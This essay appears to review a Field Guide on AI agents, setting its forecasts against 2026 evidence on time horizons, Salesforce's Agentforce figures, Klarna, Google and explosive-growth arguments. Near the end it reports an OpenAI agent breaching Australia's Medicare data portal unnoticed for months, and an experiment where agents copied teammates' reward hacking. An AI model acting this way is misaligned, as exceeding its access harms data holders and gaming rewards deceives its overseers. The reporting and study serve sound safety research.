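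OpenAI accepts that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original ones, Newsroom America reports. According to company figures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing complex code for running models. Because success varies so much between kinds of work, the length of a task is a poor guide to whether an agent will complete it.

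Naam's ratios probably exaggerate the gap. The long horizons in his comparison are estimates converted from Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, not METR measurements, so any error in the conversion affects the ratios. The task times may also be based on different kinds of people. METR's are for skilled newcomers, while OpenAI's are probably for people who know its systems. If newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long, as they did on METR's own code, this difference alone would cut the factor of 33 to about 2 to 7.

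Impossible tasks could account for some of the rest, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. METR made sure that a person could complete every task in its original set, but nobody checks this for ordinary work. Suppose one task in ten is impossible, whatever its length. An agent would then have to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With the same β of 0.6, its 80% horizon would be almost nine times shorter than its 50% horizon, instead of five.

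Naam's stronger argument is that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. Differences in how time is measured can't explain a gap that keeps widening. A plausible explanation is that progress on work outside programming and mathematics has not sped up as much. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the measures that show faster progress are concentrated in those two fields, where a computer can easily check the answers and developers can use those checks to train models.

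But on longer tasks, those of two to four hours, the success rate in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) rises from 23% in March to 46% in October. On METR's curve, again with a β of 0.6, that is about 1.8 doublings of the horizon in seven months, or one every four months. This assumes that staff gave the agents similar tasks in both months, which may not be true, since people tend to give better agents harder work. On this evidence, OpenAI's agents have improved on real tasks at nearly the pace of METR's trend, though from a much lower starting point, and are still too unreliable on short tasks for the 80% horizon to show the improvement.

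## The expectation of millions or billions of agents

METR's trend concerns what a single agent can do. Kraprayoon, Williams and Fayyaz also consider how many agents there might be, relying on people who sell them. They write that some industry leaders claim "millions or billions of agents" could soon be doing complex tasks across society. A footnote names Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business-software company Salesforce, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The Field Guide also quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI on how soon agents would matter to employers.

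Zuckerberg said in 2024 that there would be "hundreds of millions or billions of different AI agents eventually", probably more than there are people. He gave no date, so nothing that happened by 2026 could have proved him wrong. The footnote cites an older remark, about wanting to "introduce AI agents to billions of people". The billions in that remark are users, and one agent can have many users.

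Altman wrote in early 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Some companies already had agents answering customers' questions, so joining the workforce was an easy standard to meet. Whether agents materially changed any company's output depends on what counts as material.

Only Benioff gave both a number and a date. The Guide reports that he predicted one billion agents in service by the end of Salesforce's fiscal year 2026 (31 January 2026). Salesforce's own announcement from September 2024 quotes his "vision" of one billion agents by the end of 2025. That same month, he told Bloomberg Television that he wanted a billion agents with customers "in the next 12 months" (Fortune, 2024). The wording is closer to a sales target than a forecast, and all three deadlines have passed.

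### Whether the billion agents arrived

In February 2026, Salesforce (2026) reported in its fiscal-year results that it had closed more than 29,000 deals for Agentforce, its platform for building agents. Agentforce's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of current subscriptions, was $800 million. Customers' agents had completed 2.4 billion tasks to date on Agentforce and Slack, the company's chat service. The results did not include the number of agents.

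These figures nearly rule out a billion agents in the ordinary sense of the word. A billion agents across 29,000 deals would average about 34,000 per deal. The average agent would bring in 80 cents a year and would have completed two or three tasks in total.

Use has grown quickly since then. Morgan's *Agentforce Revenue Surges Past $1B* (2026) reports that Agentforce's recurring revenue had passed $1 billion by May. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) reports 7.2 billion tasks for the latest quarter, up from a restated 4 billion in an earlier period. Even at this rate, a billion agents would average only about seven tasks each in three months. The total also covers AI features that may not be agents, and the restatement means it isn't directly comparable with February's 2.4 billion.

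Salesforce's December results had no separate revenue figure for Agentforce, according to Faisal (2026), in *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters*. Outsiders therefore have less information about the product than before. Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*, reports that Benioff told analysts the company was seeing "incredible acceleration in adoption and consumption of our AI products". Task counts can support a claim about consumption, but they don't show how much customers value the tasks.

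### What counts as one agent

Progress toward Benioff's target also depends on how one counts agents. A PepsiCo executive said in October 2025 that the company had rolled out Agentforce to 1.5 million stores, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). That could count as one agent if all the stores use the same system, 1.5 million if each store's version counts separately, or even more if every conversation counts as a new agent.

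| Unit | What it is | Salesforce's latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Deal | A contract for Agentforce, paid or unpaid | Over 29,000 (February 2026) |
| Agent | A system set up for a purpose, such as a shop's online assistant | No total found |
| Running copy | One session of that system, such as a chat with one customer | No total found |
| Task | One completed piece of work, such as looking up an order | 7.2 billion in a quarter (December 2026) |

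A deal may not produce a working agent, or even be paid. Salesforce (2025) described just over 3,000 of its first 5,000 deals as paid. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Benioff put the number of paid deals at over 9,500 in December 2025. The 29,000 deals announced in February were 50% more than a quarter earlier, so there must have been about 19,000 in December, of which roughly half were paid. In SiliconANGLE's *Salesforce beats expectations as it doubles down on AI agents* (2026), the analyst Rebecca Wettemann said the company still had to show customers moving agents into production at scale.

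The nearest thing to a count of agents comes from Salesforce's *Agentic Enterprise Index* (2026), which found that the average number of agents per organisation had nearly tripled in a year but gave no starting number. The data cover only businesses with working agents in every month from February 2025 to April 2026, which excludes any that stopped using agents or started late. If each of the 29,000 deals had led to 100 agents, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the total would be 2.9 million. Even one supplier could therefore plausibly account for millions of agents, but not a billion.

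If every running copy counts as an agent, Salesforce may well have passed a billion. By that count, so would any popular chatbot that can search the web, and the total would be a poor measure of how much work people have handed over. The right unit depends on the purpose. Someone studying the economy would want to know about tasks and their value, while a regulator tracing a harmful action would need to find the particular copy that took it. The Field Guide lists unique IDs for agents as one possible safeguard, and any such scheme would need a rule about which copies get their own ID.

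Morgan reports that Benioff made another forecast in May 2026, saying, "In two years there will be more agents using Slack than people." This one may be easier to check, if Salesforce publishes how many Slack accounts belong to agents.

### What adoption depends on

Kraprayoon, Williams and Fayyaz are more careful about adoption than the executives they quote. They expect it to depend on performance, cost and reliability.

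Performance includes breadth, because most jobs involve many kinds of task. An agent that replaced an executive assistant would have to handle almost anything that came up in a day. Narrow agents can still be valuable. The Field Guide gives the example of an agent that reproduces the results of academic papers from their code and data, work that takes experts millions of hours a year. It cites the RE-Bench comparison, in which an agent's run cost far less than an expert's time, but says the computing cost of an agent good enough to replace a worker is very uncertain. Reliability matters because a company that still needs a person to check an agent's work has automated only part of the job.

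The Field Guide expected agents like those of early 2025 to spread first where work is structured and repetitive, there are few surprises, feedback is quick, and someone is already there to notice mistakes. Customer service has all these features.

Salesforce's figures by industry fit that expectation. Retailers account for 22% of the monthly tasks in its index, travel and financial services for about 10% each, the public sector for 0.5%, and manufacturing for 0.3%. For most of the year, retail agents averaged only one or two actions. Even among committed customers, and in results that Salesforce chose to publish, agents passed 32% of customer conversations to a person. This rate held steady as the number of conversations rose.

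In the same index, holiday sales grew 8% at retailers with agents and 2% at those without. This is weak evidence that agents increase sales, since retailers that were already growing may have been more willing to try them.

Cost is harder to judge, because the price of running a model is a poor guide to what an agent costs an organisation. Salesforce charges about $0.10 per action or $2 per conversation, according to The Next Web's *29,000 Agentforce deals and a 30 per cent stock decline* (2026). The city of Kyle, Texas, has used Agentforce to handle more than 12,000 requests from residents since March 2025, nearly 90% of them resolved at first contact. The city also doubled its spending on Salesforce to $300,000. If the extra $150,000 paid only for the agent, each request cost roughly $12, six times the list price of a conversation, but the money may have bought other things too.

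Companies have also adopted agents more slowly than some buyers expected. At Salesforce's conference in October 2025, even its own customers were surprised by the slow pace, SiliconANGLE reported. By May 2026, according to Morgan, the debate was over whether use was spreading or still concentrated in pilots at a few large customers.

### Klarna and Google

The Guide's best-known example of early adoption is Klarna, a Swedish payments company. Klarna claimed in 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of customer-service chats, doing the work of 700 full-time staff, and satisfying customers as well as human staff did. Klarna's spending on customer service and operations fell by 14% that year.

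In May 2025, a month after the Guide came out, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was again recruiting people for customer service. He said it had put too much weight on cost and quality had suffered. This undercuts the claim about satisfaction, at least for some customers. But Klarna kept the assistant, and in November 2025 said it was doing the work of 853 full-time staff. A company can hire people for the difficult cases while software handles more of the routine ones, as one would expect from the Guide's reliability condition.

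Klarna's figures of 700 and 853 employees are also estimates of work, not counts of people it dismissed. They depend on how long a person would have taken to handle the same chats and whether customers would have contacted a person about all of them.

Google's case is weaker evidence about agents. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Much of this probably came from tools that suggest the next few lines as a programmer types. These tools have little agency by the Guide's definition, because the programmer decides what to build and whether to keep each suggestion.

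According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), AI was writing most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory also reported no significant speed-up in its overall AI progress. Because AI can write much more of the code while people stay involved, the share it writes is a better measure of how programmers work than of how many a company could do without.

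### The argument for explosive growth

The Guide connects large numbers of capable agents to a much bigger claim, that AI could greatly speed up economic growth. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2024), examine whether AI could make growth about ten times faster. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while one growing at 30% doubles in less than three.

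The core of the argument is that companies can build more machines but can't build more workers. A standard economic model shows why this matters:

output = A × capital^(1/3) × labour^(2/3)

A stands for the level of technology, and the exponents are typical values. If companies double their capital but not their workers, output rises by only 26%. If agents can do any worker's job, companies can get more labour by buying computers. They can then double both inputs, which doubles output, and spend the proceeds on more agents. Some of those agents could do research that raises A, so growth would keep accelerating.

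All of this depends on agents being able to replace workers in nearly every job. The critics cited in the Guide, including the economist Matt Clancy and Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, doubt that they will be able to. AI may continue to struggle with physical tasks, companies may have trouble connecting digital systems to physical production, and AI may stop improving before it can do most jobs.

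The last of these objections has weakened since April 2025 because METR's time horizons have grown so quickly, but the others haven't. If half the work of making a product is physical and both halves are necessary, then even agents that did the non-physical half instantly and for free would let the same workforce at most double its output. That would be an enormous gain, but it would happen once, and growth would then slow until machines could do the physical half too.

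Measured growth has been far from explosive so far. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%. Most of the money goes on imports, which add nothing to GDP. The gain is about 0.6% if the effect of the accompanying stock market boom is included. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large".

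Nearly all of the gain Furman measures comes from spending on AI and rising share prices. The explosive-growth argument is about the work agents do once the data centres exist, so his figures don't refute it. They do show that agents have not yet produced anything like the effect it describes, which is unsurprising because most still depend on people.

### The two scenarios and the events of 2026

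The Guide includes two short pieces of fiction, both set in a world with billions of agents. The Guide says that neither is necessarily the most likely future and that most possible futures lie somewhere between the two.

In "Agent-Driven Renaissance", governments and companies have given almost everyone access to agents through a global scheme. Agents remind elderly people to take their medicine, help citizens claim benefits and speed up medical research. Criminals use agents too, but other agents help people recognise scams. Only agents with a unique ID can use financial trading platforms, and software logs what agents do so that users and regulators can look for anything unusual.

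"Agents Run Amok" has few such safeguards. Agents that nobody has updated or supervised for years keep thousands of shell companies going and buy up abandoned shopping malls, driving up property prices. Criminal agents lock hospitals out of their medical records. Investigators can't tell who is behind the attacks, and often can't shut down a harmful agent even when they find it. Companies that avoid agents fall behind their competitors. Wealthy people can afford far more agents than anyone else. Some workers displaced by agents join radical movements against automation.

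Both stories have the same number of agents, so the difference between them comes from oversight and access. The failure of Benioff's forecast therefore matters less to the Field Guide's case than it might seem, because weak oversight can cause harm with far fewer than a billion agents.

For example, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June 2026, and the government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The breach was far smaller than the hospital attacks in "Agents Run Amok", and the agent belonged to a well-known company, not a criminal gang. The government's delay of about three months in detecting the breach is closer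 to that scenario, because the more hopeful one depends on authorities being able to see what agents are doing.

Agents can also cause harm by influencing one another. The authors imagine swarms of agents exploiting each other's weaknesses. Sumer Vaid tested a simpler kind of influence in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), which reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheating did little to prevent this, and agents went on to cheat on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

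These were experiments, so they don't show how often cheating spreads among agents companies use. But they do show a problem with testing agents one at a time. A company could find that an agent almost never cheats by itself, then deploy several hundred copies that can see each other's work and end up with cheating throughout the group.
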